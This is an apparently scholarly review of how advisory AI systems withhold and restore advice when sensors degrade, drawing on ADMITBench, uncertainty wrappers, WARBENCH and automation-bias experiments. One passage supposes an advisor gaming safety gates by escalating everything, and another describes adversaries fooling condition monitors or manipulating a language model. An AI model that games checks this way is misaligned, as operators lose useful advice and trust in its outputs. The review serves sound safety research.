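A system that restricts its advice has to measure operating conditions, estimate how reliable each type of advice is under those conditions, withhold the types that are too unreliable, tell the user what it has withheld, and restore them when conditions improve. Most published designs cover only some of these steps, and they are usually built for detectors or automatic controllers rather than systems that advise people.

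### Measuring the condition

In *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*, Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) describe a condition monitor they built at the German Aerospace Center for cameras in automated driving. It computes twelve properties of each image, including brightness, contrast, sharpness and the share of overexposed pixels. A normalizing flow, a small neural network that learns how common each combination of values is, then gives the image a quality score. Images score higher the more they resemble the training images.

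The researchers tested the monitor on five images, to which they added darkness, noise, simulated dirt, blur, lens flare or shifted rows of pixels at ten strengths. The monitor could detect all six, but when they replaced the twelve properties with features from a standard image-recognition network, it could not reliably detect any of them. They explain that such features represent what an image shows and change little with small disturbances.

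The score measures how unusual an image is, not how badly the detector will do on it. Images from a driving simulator scored very differently from real photographs, though no camera had failed. This is a problem for testing each type of advice with simulated faults, because a monitor trained on real data may flag the simulation itself.

Engineers can also write a separate test for each known fault. *JW-ASTClaw* (Tong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach for a solar telescope in China that a language model helps to run. Wind shifts the telescope between exposures, which produces unusual variation in a ring near the edge of the sun's image. The system flags an image when the standard deviation in that ring exceeds 9.5. It flagged 29 of 176 images, matching manual inspection. But the researchers had lowered the threshold from 12 to 9.5 after adding data from more seasons, and they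 seem to have checked it on the same data. The match therefore probably overstates how well the test would work on new images.

A test for a specific fault makes it easier to work out which advice the fault has made unreliable. A general score can catch faults that nobody listed, but the designer then doesn't know whether to withhold the diagnosis, the instruction or both.

### Estimating reliability under each condition

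Uncertainty wrappers, which Kläs and Jöckel described in 2020, are meant to estimate how often a model's advice is wrong in given conditions, such as rain. A wrapper is a separate program around an existing model of any kind. Its design follows Kläs and Vollmer's earlier classification of errors by source, which *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI* (2018) summarises. The sources are the limits of the model itself, poor input data, and use of the model outside the setting for which its developers trained and validated it.

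*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) explains a wrapper using the example of a program that reads traffic signs. One part estimates the chance that the car is outside the intended setting, for example by checking its GPS coordinates against the intended region. Another part measures factors that affect input quality and passes them to a decision tree. Each leaf of the tree covers one combination of factors and has an uncertainty estimate. The wrapper combines the results from both parts into one estimate for the current input.

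Suppose the tree splits on rain and then on darkness, which gives four leaves. An engineer runs the sign reader on labelled images and counts the errors in each leaf. If the leaf for dry days has 45 images and no errors, the engineer can claim with 90% confidence that the error rate there is below 5%. If the leaf for rainy nights has only 10 images and no errors, the engineer can only claim a rate below 21%. A wrapper that reports these upper bounds therefore gives higher ones for rare conditions, even where the model has made no mistakes. To include the risk of leaving the intended setting, the engineer can count every answer outside it as wrong. With a 10% chance of being outside and a 5% error rate inside, the answer is right at least 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the time.

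*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) lists wrappers and conformal prediction as methods that can give statistical guarantees. Both lose those guarantees when the data change. A wrapper still makes the operating condition explicit, and *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) notes that experts can read and check its decision tree. An engineer who notices that no branch concerns dirt on the lens can object before anyone uses the system. The same paper extends wrappers to answers that combine several measurements from one source. Repeated measurements may add little when a single fault affects them all, as with ten photographs taken through the same dirty lens.

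A decision tree also has sharp boundaries, so a slight increase in rain can move a case into another leaf and change the estimate abruptly. Advice that depends on the estimate could then appear and disappear from one minute to the next.

To restrict advisory output, a designer could build a separate wrapper for each recommendation type, with its own set of conditions. The tree for diagnoses might split on the health of the temperature sensors, and the tree for valve instructions on the health of the flow meter. The papers' examples are simpler, with traffic signs in one and a yes-or-no medical classification in another. A wrapper estimates only *a*, so someone still has to measure *h*, the accuracy of the unaided user.

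### How long a reading stays good enough

Old data can be good enough for one type of advice and too old for another. Chang (2026) gives a formula for this in TRACE-RealWorld (*TRW*), a set of rules for deciding whether a prediction about the physical world is still fresh enough to act on. Chang demonstrates TRW on simulated flood rescues over a map of a real river delta.

Suppose that boats can use a channel only while the water stays below a limit. At the last reading, the level was a distance *d* below that limit. Since then, it has moved up and down at random, with no trend and with volatility *σ*. The probability that it is above the limit after time *t* is Φ(−*d* / (*σ*√*t*)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the designer accepts a probability *η* of being wrong, the reading supports the decision to send a boat until

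*τ* = *d*² / (*σ*²·*z*²)

where *z* is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability *η*.

For example, suppose the water is 0.5 metres below the limit, with a volatility of 0.2 metres over one hour. The reading is usable for 2.3 hours at an accepted risk of 5%, and for about 70 minutes at 1%. A 90-minute-old reading would therefore support a trip by an empty boat that can turn back, if 5% is acceptable there, but not an evacuation for which the accepted risk is 1%. Chang sets the accepted risk by the loss that a wrong decision would cause. If the water has to stay below the limit for the whole trip and not just at one moment, the 5% deadline shrinks by about 30%, to 1.6 hours.

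The formula assumes exact readings and a water level with no trend, which poorly describes a river in flood. Chang restricts the result to that model and uses fixed limits in the working system. A prediction passes if its support score is at least 0.60, its unfamiliarity score is at most 0.35, its uncertainty is at most 0.30, it looks no more than eight steps ahead, and the latest observation is no more than 30 minutes old. The route probabilities were well calibrated on development data, but Chang calls the support and unfamiliarity scores heuristic and does not claim they are calibrated. The limits of 0.60 and 0.35 therefore don't correspond to known error rates.

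In the simulated missions, Chang compared refreshing data when a decision needed it with refreshing at fixed intervals. Refreshing when needed led to fewer actions on stale data but was not better overall on cost, coverage or rescue outcomes. Checks that stop stale advice also use time and sensor trips, and some chances for rescue are lost while the system waits. The gate controls when the system sends out boats, so the results apply to advice only by analogy.

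### Applying the permitted set

The three levels of authority that Misra and colleagues define in *ADMITBench* come closest to a set of permitted kinds of advice. At A0, the advisor may explain, set priorities, recommend checks and suggest escalation, but it may not give instructions to change the plant. At A1, it may also propose limited corrective actions for a person to approve if the procedure's preconditions hold. At A2, it may propose actions within a fixed vocabulary and operating range, and the safety limits still apply.

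The level may fall during an episode because of degraded evidence, abnormal conditions or site policy. It can't be raised on the basis of model output that recommends broader action. At the reactor, a suspect flow meter could move the advisor from A1 to A0, which would remove every corrective instruction. The reactor table in the first section is more fine-grained because it still allows the instruction to lower the feed.

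*ADMITBench* also tests each proposed action against five gates. The failures in this table are illustrative.

| Gate | What it checks | A failure at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The record of the proposal is complete and valid | The proposal names no valve setting |
| T1 | The evidence is available, current and consistent | The proposal relies on the suspect flow reading |
| T2 | The advisor understands the hazard well enough to justify the action | It proposes more feed without noticing that cooling may be failing |
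| T3 | Authority, procedure and reversibility allow the action | It gives a valve instruction at level A0 |
| T4 | The predicted physical consequences are acceptable | The temperature passes its limit before the action takes effect |

A proposal that fails any gate gets no score. One that passes all five gets a weighted average, with 15% for evidence, 15% for understanding the hazard, 20% for admissibility, 30% for consequences and 20% for usefulness (a separate tier, T5). Without the gates, a proposal with a zero for evidence and full marks elsewhere would still score 0.85. The last tier, T6, keeps a record so that a reviewer can reconstruct the verdict.

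The actions "verify", "hold" and "escalate" can pass the gates like any other, and sometimes only they can. In one case for a distillation column, for example, the advisor lacks the authority to change the plant and has to escalate. An advisor could exploit this by escalating everything. The check for unsafe delay in T4 and the ranking by usefulness in T5 should catch this, but how well they do so depends on the cases and rules that engineers write for each plant.

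T4 is also weak when sensors fail. It can simulate the effects of a proposed action, but if the simulation starts from the wrong coolant flow, T4 may approve a harmful valve setting. T4's reliability therefore depends on T1's judgement of the evidence, and T1 relies on trust flags supplied with the scenario.

*ADMITBench* is an offline evaluation framework written by people at the company Refiant and at Imperial College London. Release 0.1.0 has two plant profiles, a reactor and a distillation column, both from the same project. It includes no hidden test cases and no results for any model. The framework is meant to test, among other things, whether models keep proposing admissible actions when evidence is degraded, which is still an open question.

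The solar telescope is a working system that combines a restriction on advice with other measures. Normally, a large language model interprets reports on clouds, image quality and solar flares and chooses what to observe. Tong and colleagues provide three fallback levels. When the network fails, the programs that report on conditions stop giving advice and return only a summary of the data, which is a restriction by recommendation type. At the same level, a smaller local model is supposed to replace the large one in making decisions. If the local model fails too, the telescope's older rule-based scheduler takes over. The last level is manual operation.

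Tong and colleagues state that the telescope never becomes less capable than it was under the older scheduler. But they have not yet compared the local model with the one it replaces, so the claim is based on the design, not on a test. The fallback starts only when the language model stops responding, so it does not start if the model responds promptly but chooses poorly. Later safety checks reject commands outside the telescope's physical limits, but they would not stop a harmless command that wastes the observation.

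### Telling the user and restoring the advice

These designs keep detailed records for later review but are less focused on the needs of the operator at the screen. The telescope logs each change of level with a time stamp. *ADMITBench* reports the first gate a proposal failed and every other check it failed. The same list could help an operator. If the flow meter is suspect and the temperature data are stale, an operator who knows only about the meter may fix it and then wonder why the valve advice has not come back.

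Chang separates two facts that a short message can easily merge. A record can show that the evidence for a claim is insufficient, and a separate entry shows what the gate did about it, such as hold or escalate. At the reactor, "coolant flow unknown" gives the operator something to investigate, while "valve advice withheld" explains why the screen has changed.

A system should restore advice only when it has evidence that conditions have improved, and it should require more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. The telescope drops to its first fallback level after three failed calls to the language model in a row and returns to normal after a single success. If a bad connection made 70% of calls fail, independently of each other, the telescope would take an average of 6.4 calls to drop out of normal mode and 3.3 calls to return. It would keep switching back and forth, and would be in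 normal mode about two-thirds of the time even though most calls were failing.

A rule that withdraws advice slowly and restores it quickly may be acceptable when a failure is obvious and loses only a few seconds. For advice based on a doubtful sensor, it seems safer to withdraw quickly and restore slowly. This calls for hysteresis, which designers of aircraft advisories have long used. But waiting doesn't help when a flow meter is stuck at a normal value, because its reading will keep looking healthy. Only a comparison with another gauge will reveal the fault.

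Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Counterfactual Sensor Selection and Safety-Gated Recognition for Autonomous Sensing Agents*, describe a system that can request new data from one sensor when its first answer looks risky. It then releases the new answer without testing whether the risk has fallen. Model updates raise a similar issue, which Chang handles more strictly by requiring each new version of the predictor to qualify again instead of inheriting the old version's permissions.

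### Comparing safety policies under seven degradations

Guo and colleagues tested their system on a program that recognises what warehouse workers are doing, such as walking, pushing a cart or handling goods, from three motion sensors worn on the body. They trained the program on data from four people, tuned it on two others and tested it on two more. With all sensors working, the program was right 76.8% of the time. They then simulated seven faults: the loss of each of the three sensors, moderate and strong noise, a gap in one sensor's data and a short delay in another's.

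For each two-second stretch of data, the system could release its answer, request one sensor's data again or hand the decision to a fallback. The researchers set the penalties at 1 for a wrong answer, 0.10 for a request and 0.30 for a handoff. Under the offer-or-withhold rule, a handoff penalty of 0.30 corresponds to a fallback that is right 70% of the time.

| Policy | Answers released at once | Wrong among those | Average cost |
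|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 100% | 33.0% | 0.330 |
| Hand off everything | 0% | – | 0.300 |
| Release if sensor quality is high enough | 14.3% | 26.6% | 0.295 |
| Release if confidence is high enough | about 33% | 14.7% | 0.250 |
| Full policy with sensor requests | 33.6% | 13.8% | 0.240 |

The costs in the first two rows and the 33% in the fourth row follow from the assigned costs and the published results. The full policy cut errors among released answers by more than half compared with releasing everything. A random policy with the same number of releases, requests and handoffs had a 32.9% error rate, so the improvement came from choosing the right cases. But the full policy handed off 57% of the data, and releasing everything is a weak comparison when handing off everything has a lower assigned cost.

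The rule based on sensor quality is the most relevant to an advisory output restriction, because it depends on the condition and ignores the model's confidence. It did barely better than handing off everything. Its share of 14.3%, or one-seventh, and its cost are what one would expect if it released every answer under one of the seven faults and none under the other six. That one fault was probably the short delay, which had the highest quality rating. The rule was therefore the simplest form of permitted set, and it withheld many answers that the confidence rule could safely release.

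This result is evidence against restricting output by condition alone when confidence scores remain informative. However, the test favored confidence scores, because the researchers tuned and tested the policies on the same kinds and strengths of fault. They note that new faults would need a separate evaluation. The test also favored sensor-quality ratings, because these came directly from the test conditions and no real monitor had to detect the faults. This made little difference, because even perfect knowledge of the fault does not show which answers are right.

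Requesting a sensor had limited benefit. Restoring a single sensor would have corrected the answer in only 12.5% of cases, though the system picked a sensor that did so in 85% of those. When the researchers raised the penalty for a request from 0.05 to 0.25, the system stopped making requests, but its average penalty stayed between 0.236 and 0.242. Prompts to verify a suspect reading may also be of little use unless that reading determines the answer. At the reactor, the coolant flow reading does, because the operator needs it to choose a valve setting.

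The average error rate of 13.8% can mislead because error rates varied widely by activity. When workers were standing, the system sent 84% of the data to a request or a handoff, and every answer it released immediately was wrong. When they were handling goods low down, 78% of the answers it released immediately were wrong. A designer could not fix this by withholding the label "standing", because these figures group the data by what workers were actually doing, not by what the system reported. The figures still support testing each type of output separately.

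Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison with sensors on a wind-turbine blade, and the error rate among released answers fell from 20.1% to 8.0%. All the data came from one lightning strike, so it is unclear whether the result would hold for other strikes.

### Language models with missing information

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, found little sign that language models become more cautious by themselves when information is missing. Such caution would make a separate restriction on an advisor built on one less necessary. They gave nine language models 136 military scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945 and asked for a plan of action. They then removed 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the sentences from the scenarios, or replaced the same shares of the information with conflicting reports from sources that seemed credible.

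Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the test, scored 0.84 out of 1 with complete information. Its score was 0.82 with 20% of the sentences missing, 0.74 with 40% and 0.52 with 60%. Conflicting reports lowered the score more, to 0.48 at 40%. According to Li and colleagues, models that lacked information often based their plans on what remained, such as a simple comparison of troop numbers, and did not consistently become cautious or ask for clarification. When reports conflicted, the models tended to pick one and ignore the other.

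The scoring covers target choice, resource allocation, timing and the protection of one's own forces, but Li and colleagues report only the total under degraded information, so a designer can't use these scores to decide which types of advice to withhold. Timing advice might fail at 20% and resource advice only at 60%, or the other way round.

The scoring scheme may also penalise caution. It has no category for asking for more information, so a model that sensibly recommended waiting for a clearer report could lose points. *ADMITBench* would at least allow that answer to pass. The three language models that did the scoring were also among the nine under test. A check against human experts on 27 scenarios supported the scoring models' legal judgements when they followed an expert checklist, but did not cover the scores for planning under degraded information. The observation that models carry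 on with confident plans is more useful for this topic than the exact scores, though it comes from the researchers' own reading of the answers.

### Reporting more when inputs are poor

Kees and colleagues take the opposite approach with a pedestrian detection system that reports more possible pedestrians when image quality drops, because missing a person can be fatal and braking for nobody usually does much less harm. They add that another sensor can check a false alarm, whereas nobody notices a miss.

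The detector gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score and reports those above a threshold. Normally this threshold is fixed, and the researchers used 0.7 for comparison. In their design it depends on the image's quality score *L*:

threshold = ½ + ½·tanh(0.15·(*L* − 33)), but never more than 0.7

An image with a score of 36 or more keeps the normal threshold. At a score of 33 the threshold is 0.5, and at 25 it is about 0.08, so the system reports almost anything that might be a person.

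The researchers tested the rule with two standard detectors. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. Both figures are per-image averages.

| Detector | Recall, fixed threshold | Recall, adjusted | Precision, fixed threshold | Precision, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | 0.428 | 0.474 | 0.996 | 0.984 |
| DETR | 0.605 | 0.627 | 0.366 | 0.349 |

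For YOLO, recall improved on 377 images and precision fell on 25, but the detector still missed more than half of the pedestrians in an average image. The test does not show that the quality monitor caused the gain, because Kees and colleagues compared their rule only with a fixed threshold of 0.7. A fixed threshold of 0.5 might have done as well. They set the midpoint of 33 near the median score of the training images, so about half of ordinary images already get a threshold of 0.5 or less.

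The case for a lower threshold also depends on the relative harm of misses and false alarms. If a miss does harm *M*, a false alarm does harm *F* and a possible pedestrian is real with probability *p*, the system should report it when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.1 for both clear and poor images. A fixed threshold of 0.7 makes sense only if a false alarm is more than twice as harmful as a miss, or if the scores are not true probabilities. Lowering the threshold further for poor images is justified if the detector is underconfident there. YOLO may be, because with the fixed threshold it missed many pedestrians in poor images, but its reports were nearly always right.

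An advisor can use both responses at once. When the reactor's temperature data are doubtful, it could warn of possible overheating at a lower threshold and also withhold instructions to change the valve. A false warning leads to an unnecessary check by the operator, while a wrong instruction can ruin a batch. Warning more has a limit, because a constant warning gives the operator no useful information. Kees and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their system, which would always report a pedestrian if the image were completely corrupted, so the car would never move.

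### Deliberate interference

The faults so far have been accidental, but an adversary who knows the rule can trigger it deliberately by degrading the inputs until the advisor withholds its advice. Jamming satellite navigation is a familiar way to degrade a vehicle's inputs. An adversary can also feed the system false data that look normal, so the monitor detects no problem and the advisor keeps giving bad advice.

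In the worked example of the ship's navigator, if someone jams the radar and the effect resembles heavy clutter, withholding advice on manoeuvres keeps accuracy at 65% instead of 57%. But if an adversary can set off the monitor in clear weather without harming the radar, they can lower accuracy from 87% to 75% with little effort. Without the restriction, accuracy would have stayed at 87%.

Deception can be much worse. If an adversary chooses the false data so that every recommended manoeuvre is wrong, and the navigator still follows 80% of the recommendations, the navigator is right at most 15% of the time. Li and colleagues similarly found that conflicting reports hurt the language models' performance more than missing reports did. A monitor that checks only for gaps, noise or old data would not detect a false report that is complete and recent.

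The earlier calculation of how many false restrictions a system can tolerate no longer applies either, because it used the average frequency of clutter and of false alarms, and an adversary can wait for the moment when advice matters most. A monitor that fails once a year may be good enough for bad weather but useless if an opponent can choose when it fails.

Designers can add a second, independent monitor, but they have to decide whether either monitor can withhold advice alone or both must agree. If either can withhold it, an adversary has to fool both monitors to keep bad advice on the screen, but only one to block advice. Requiring both to agree makes blocking harder and deception easier. The better choice depends on how well the user copes without advice. The navigator is right 75% of the time alone, so losing the advice does far less harm than being deceived, and either monitor should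 be able to withhold it. A user who is nearly helpless without advice might need a system that requires both monitors to agree, or a second source of advice that uses different sensors.

The *ADMITBench* rules on evidence and authority prevent an adversary who manipulates the language model from using it to vouch for a false document or to gain access to stronger instructions. Neither rule helps if the adversary controls a trusted sensor at the plant. Misra and colleagues recommend adversarial test cases for a later release, including conflicting and stale evidence.

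The image monitor scores properties of the whole picture, so a small change to one part could hide a pedestrian while barely changing the score. Kees and colleagues say that local image quality may matter more than global quality for detecting pedestrians, and they plan to work on this. Their tests and those of Guo and colleagues used faults generated by a fixed procedure, so the tests show how the systems respond to accidents but not to someone who studies the monitor and adapts.

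## Experiments with people: information or recommendations from an unreliable aid

A designer who doesn't know *a*, the accuracy of the advice, or *h*, the accuracy of the unaided user, still has to decide which advice the system should drop when a sensor fails. The obvious default is to drop recommendations first and keep readings and diagnoses, which assumes that a wrong recommendation does more harm than wrong or incomplete information. Psychologists have tested that assumption since at least 1990, mostly with simulated aircraft, military tasks and industrial processes.

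### Status displays and commands

Crocoll and Coury (1990), in *Status or Recommendation*, gave people an aid for identifying aircraft. Some participants saw information about an aircraft's status, some saw a recommendation and some saw both. All three versions helped when the aid was right, but when it was wrong, performance suffered least among the people who saw only status information.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) ran a similar comparison with pilots in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*. Ice on either the wing or the tail can make an aircraft stall, but the two cases require nearly opposite responses, such as lowering or raising the nose. A status display showed pilots where the ice was, and a command display showed them what to do with the controls. Twenty-seven pilots, nine with each display and nine with neither, flew 20 simulated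 approaches in icing. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but pilots given inaccurate information or commands did worse than those with no aid, especially with the command display.

The status display was therefore safer than the command display but still unsafe, because a pilot who wrongly believes the ice is on the tail will choose the response for a tail stall without being told to.

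In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007), eighteen participants chose which friendly unit should attack which enemy target. They worked with an aid that organised the relevant information, or with one of three aids that recommended choices, and the aid was right 80% or 60% of the time. At 80%, a wrong recommendation reduced accuracy more than wrong information did. At 60%, both kinds of error reduced accuracy, and the information aid no longer had an advantage.

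The difference might depend on reliability because users may follow more of the advice from a better aid, so each of its errors, though rarer, does more damage. In the simple model behind the offer-or-withhold rule, a user who would be right with probability *h* alone and follows a share *r* of all advice is right with probability (1 − *r*)·*h* when the recommendation is wrong. The wrong recommendation therefore lowers the chance of a right decision by *r*·*h*. Suppose the user would be right 75% of the time alone. If the user follows 90% of the advice from a dependable aid, a wrong recommendation lowers that chance to 7.5%. If the user follows only 60% of the advice from a poor aid, the chance falls to 30%.

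When an advisor has worked well for months and then loses a sensor, its user follows nearly all of its advice. The experiment at 80% reliability found the clearest case for information over recommendations when users relied on the aid this heavily. The experiment differs in that its participants worked with an aid of constant reliability and could learn how often it failed.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

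In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues tested a situation closer to a sudden fault in the aid. Participants ran a simulated process and diagnosed its faults with an aid that was right on every trial until it failed for the first time. At that failure, one group received a wrong diagnosis and another received none. Both groups became slower and less accurate, but the wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy much more than the missing one.

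Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. In this experiment, wrong advice did more harm than failure to flag a problem, which supports withholding advice that is probably wrong. But the advice was a diagnosis, which the usual default would keep on the screen. Together with the icing results, this suggests that a diagnosis based on a bad sensor should sometimes be among the first things the system withholds.

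People often cite a much larger body of evidence in support of the default. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which three of them co-wrote. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which rises when a machine takes over more of the four functions from gathering information to acting, or does more within one of them. The "lumberjack effect" is the idea that more automation helps more while it works and hurts more when it fails, just as taller trees fall harder.

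For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by performance, and used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Tau is +1 if the rankings match and −1 if one reverses the other. They then looked separately at six experiments that compared support for understanding a situation with support for choosing an action.

| Performance as automation increases | Average tau, all experiments with data | Average tau, six experiments comparing information with action support |
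|---|---|---|
| While the automation works | +0.51 | +0.68 |
| After it breaks down | −0.34 | −0.90 |

The figure of −0.90 comes from only two of the six experiments, because the other four did not measure performance after a breakdown. It is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that recommendations are riskier than information. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch published both experiments, one in 2011, with a tau of −1, and the other in 2012, in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, with a tau of −0.82. Crocoll and Coury, Sarter and Schroeder, and Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman are among the other four, and contribute only to the figure for automation that works.

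Tau also doesn't show how large an effect is, because the researchers ranked one condition above another whenever the difference was statistically significant, however small it was. The sign of tau can be misleading too. Suppose an experiment has a group without an aid and three groups with increasing degrees of automation. If all three aids beat no aid by the same amount, tau is 3 / √(6 × 3), or +0.71, although no aid is better than another. The meta-analysis gives this value for Crocoll and Coury.

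More importantly, "breakdown" in the meta-analysis means that the automation stopped completely and people had to do the task by hand, not that it gave wrong advice. When people followed wrong advice, the researchers counted this as a sign of lost situation awareness, meaning awareness of what the system and its surroundings are doing. Tau for situation awareness was only −0.29, across eleven experiments with mixed results.

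The result after a breakdown is therefore evidence of how much losing advice harms performance. People who have relied on recommendations do worse when the recommendations disappear than people who relied on less automation. Wickens, Onnasch and their co-authors suggest that choosing actions oneself maintains the awareness needed to take over. If so, a designer should measure *h* with people who are used to the recommendations and have just lost them. Measuring it with people who never had the aid would probably overestimate *h* and make the restriction look better than it is.

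Researchers dispute whether the effect applies to experts. Most of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested expert operators on realistic control tasks in a full-scope simulator and did not find the trade-off. Critics called this "no proper test" in the title of their reply. A fair test does need automation that helps while it works, since otherwise a failure has no benefit to remove.

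In a response to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning add that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and they doubt that experimental results can predict performance in complex systems. If they are right, a plant cannot take its permitted set from the psychology literature or assume that losing advice won't affect its experienced operators. It would have to try the restriction in its own simulator.

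### Pilots with and without recommendations

Zhang and colleagues tested their four versions of the diversion aid on 32 airline pilots, eight for each version. The pilots worked through three events in a flight simulator while thinking aloud. The third event tested overreliance. About an hour before landing, the pilots learned that Hamburg airport had closed because of a power outage. The aid's first recommendation was Hanover, the usual alternative, which has good ground connections to Hamburg. But other flights to Hamburg would also divert there, and Hanover was running out of room. The aid did not consider traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it considered only the factors in its table.

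| Version of the aid | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| No AI support | 1 of 8 |
| Highlighted constraints, no recommendations | 4 of 8 |
| Highlights in normal flight, recommendations in an emergency | 3 of 8 |
| Recommendations in an emergency | 6 of 8 |

Only the comparison between recommendations and no AI support was statistically significant, with a one-sided *p* of 0.02. Correcting for the researchers' three comparisons would raise it to 0.06. The comparison that matters most for the default is between recommendations (six pilots) and highlights alone (four pilots). The same kind of test gives a *p* of 0.30 here, so chance could easily explain the difference. If the true rates were 75% and 50%, an experiment would need about 58 pilots in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

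Highlights also misled people. Seven of the eight pilots without AI support diverted to Berlin, whose runway was slightly wet. They either said the wetness was not critical or did not mention it. The versions with highlights marked the runway in red, and many pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they judged the runway fine. Only four of the eight pilots who had highlights but no recommendations chose Berlin. The runway figure was correct, but the harm came from the threshold for marking it red, which reflected a judgement about what should worry a pilot.

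Removing the recommendations did not slow the pilots down. After an engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided 85 seconds faster on average than pilots without AI support, and pilots with only highlights decided 99 seconds faster. In the second event, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea. Pilots who had used the highlights in normal flight and then received a recommendation decided 82 seconds faster than pilots who received only the recommendation, although the evidence for this difference was weaker (*p* = 0.07). Many in the faster group had already picked an airport in case of an emergency, and the recommendation confirmed their choice. The others had to check the recommendation from scratch.

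The recommendation made no visible difference to the pilots' choice in that second event. Thirty-one of the 32 chose Casablanca, including all but one of those without AI support. The researchers had expected resistance, because pilots in an earlier discussion group had preferred to land in Europe. Giving or withholding a recommendation does little harm when nearly everyone reaches the same answer unaided.

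Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, and eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. Thirty said the greatest benefit was a quick overview of information they now have to collect from several places. An advisor that stops giving recommendations but keeps such an overview might therefore still provide most of what these pilots valued. However, their preference does not show that they make better decisions with only the overview.

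The Hanover recommendation was also wrong for a reason that would probably not trigger an advisory output restriction. All the aid's inputs were accurate, so a condition monitor that checks for broken sensors or old data would have found nothing. The aid's recommendation was wrong because of the traffic, which was outside the system. Two of the pilots who received recommendations did think of the traffic, and both had worked out their own options without starting from the aid's list.

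### After the advice stops

Poulidis, Ge and colleagues studied recommendations that were almost always right. About 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of them with master titles, played full games. In some games, an "action signal" showed them the best move at critical moments. In others, an "attention signal" marked the critical moments without showing a move. In the rest, they had no help.

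Both signals improved play compared with no help, and action signals improved the immediate move the most. But after an action signal, players made more mistakes and took longer over the following moves, which they played without help. They played those moves better after an attention signal. One participant, quoted in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating."

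The researchers attribute the decline to reduced effort and a broken train of thought, but the chess positions themselves may also have contributed. A computer's best move can lead to a position that the player would never have chosen and does not understand, so the next move is more difficult however hard the player tries. Similarly, a reactor operator who follows an instruction to change the feed and the valve together may find the plant in an unfamiliar state just as the instructions stop.

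This cost can arise even when the advice is correct, which is a separate reason to favour attention signals. It also matters when a restriction takes effect, because an advisor that gives instructions until a sensor fails withdraws them from someone who has recently been following instead of thinking. An advisor that mostly draws attention to problems leaves its user better prepared. Attention signals gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of action signals, but weaker players gained less from them. Restricting an advisor to attention signals might therefore suit a senior operator but leave a trainee with little help.

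Poulidis and his co-authors recommend action signals when speed matters more than reflection, provided that the signals are reliable. Equipment failure often makes the signals less reliable just when they would be most useful, because an emergency leaves the user less time to think.

### Information before the recommendation

A designer can delay a recommendation until the user has looked at the evidence, instead of removing it. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh tested this order in two online studies of 90 people each, reported in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023). Participants decided whether to land a probe on Mars. An "AI Mission Computer" advised them whether to land, using answers the researchers had fixed in advance. It was right every time in one study and 60% of the time in the other.

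Some participants first saw the state of the surroundings (the positions of navigation satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry), while others started with the proposed trajectory. Everyone made a provisional decision, then saw the computer's recommendation and could change their decision. In the study with the less accurate computer, the errors occurred under a specific condition that the researchers did not reveal. Participants who had first seen the surroundings made better judgements and were better at working out when the computer was wrong.

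This study is unusually relevant because the aid's reliability depended on the conditions. It suggests that users can do some of the condition monitor's work if they see the right information. However, that information and the computer's assessment of the surroundings were always correct. The study shows that good information protects people from bad recommendations, but it doesn't show what happens when one failed sensor makes both the information and the recommendations wrong.

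*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) compared the same contextual information with one-sentence explanations of the computer's choice. Across 180 participants, both led to equal agreement on final decisions, but people who saw the context less often relied on the computer when they shouldn't have and identified its errors more accurately. The comparison is weakened because the context group's data came from the earlier studies and the researchers ran the explanation group later. The participants were also lay people with no time limit.

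A restriction should keep the readings that let the user check the recommendation independently. At the reactor, the user could check it against a temperature trend and a local gauge, but displaying the suspect flow reading more prominently would not help with this.

### Silence read as an all-clear

The main objection to withholding advice is that people may take its absence as advice. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) found signs of this in *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography*. A CAD program marks areas of a breast X-ray that might contain cancer, and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient. Twenty readers examined 60 cases with the program's marks. Thirty of the cases contained cancer, and the researchers chose these so that the program had processed half of them incorrectly. Nineteen other readers later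 examined the same 60 cases without the program.

On average, readers with the program found fewer of the cancers than readers without it. The difference was greatest for the cancers that the program had failed to mark correctly. When the program leaves an image unmarked, readers may feel that someone has already searched the whole image, which they would otherwise have to do themselves.

The experiment exaggerates how often the problem would arise, because its program failed on far more cancers than a useful product would. The two groups also took part at different times, so differences between the readers could explain some of the gap. Still, people missed problems because the machine did not flag them, which closely fits the definition of automation bias.

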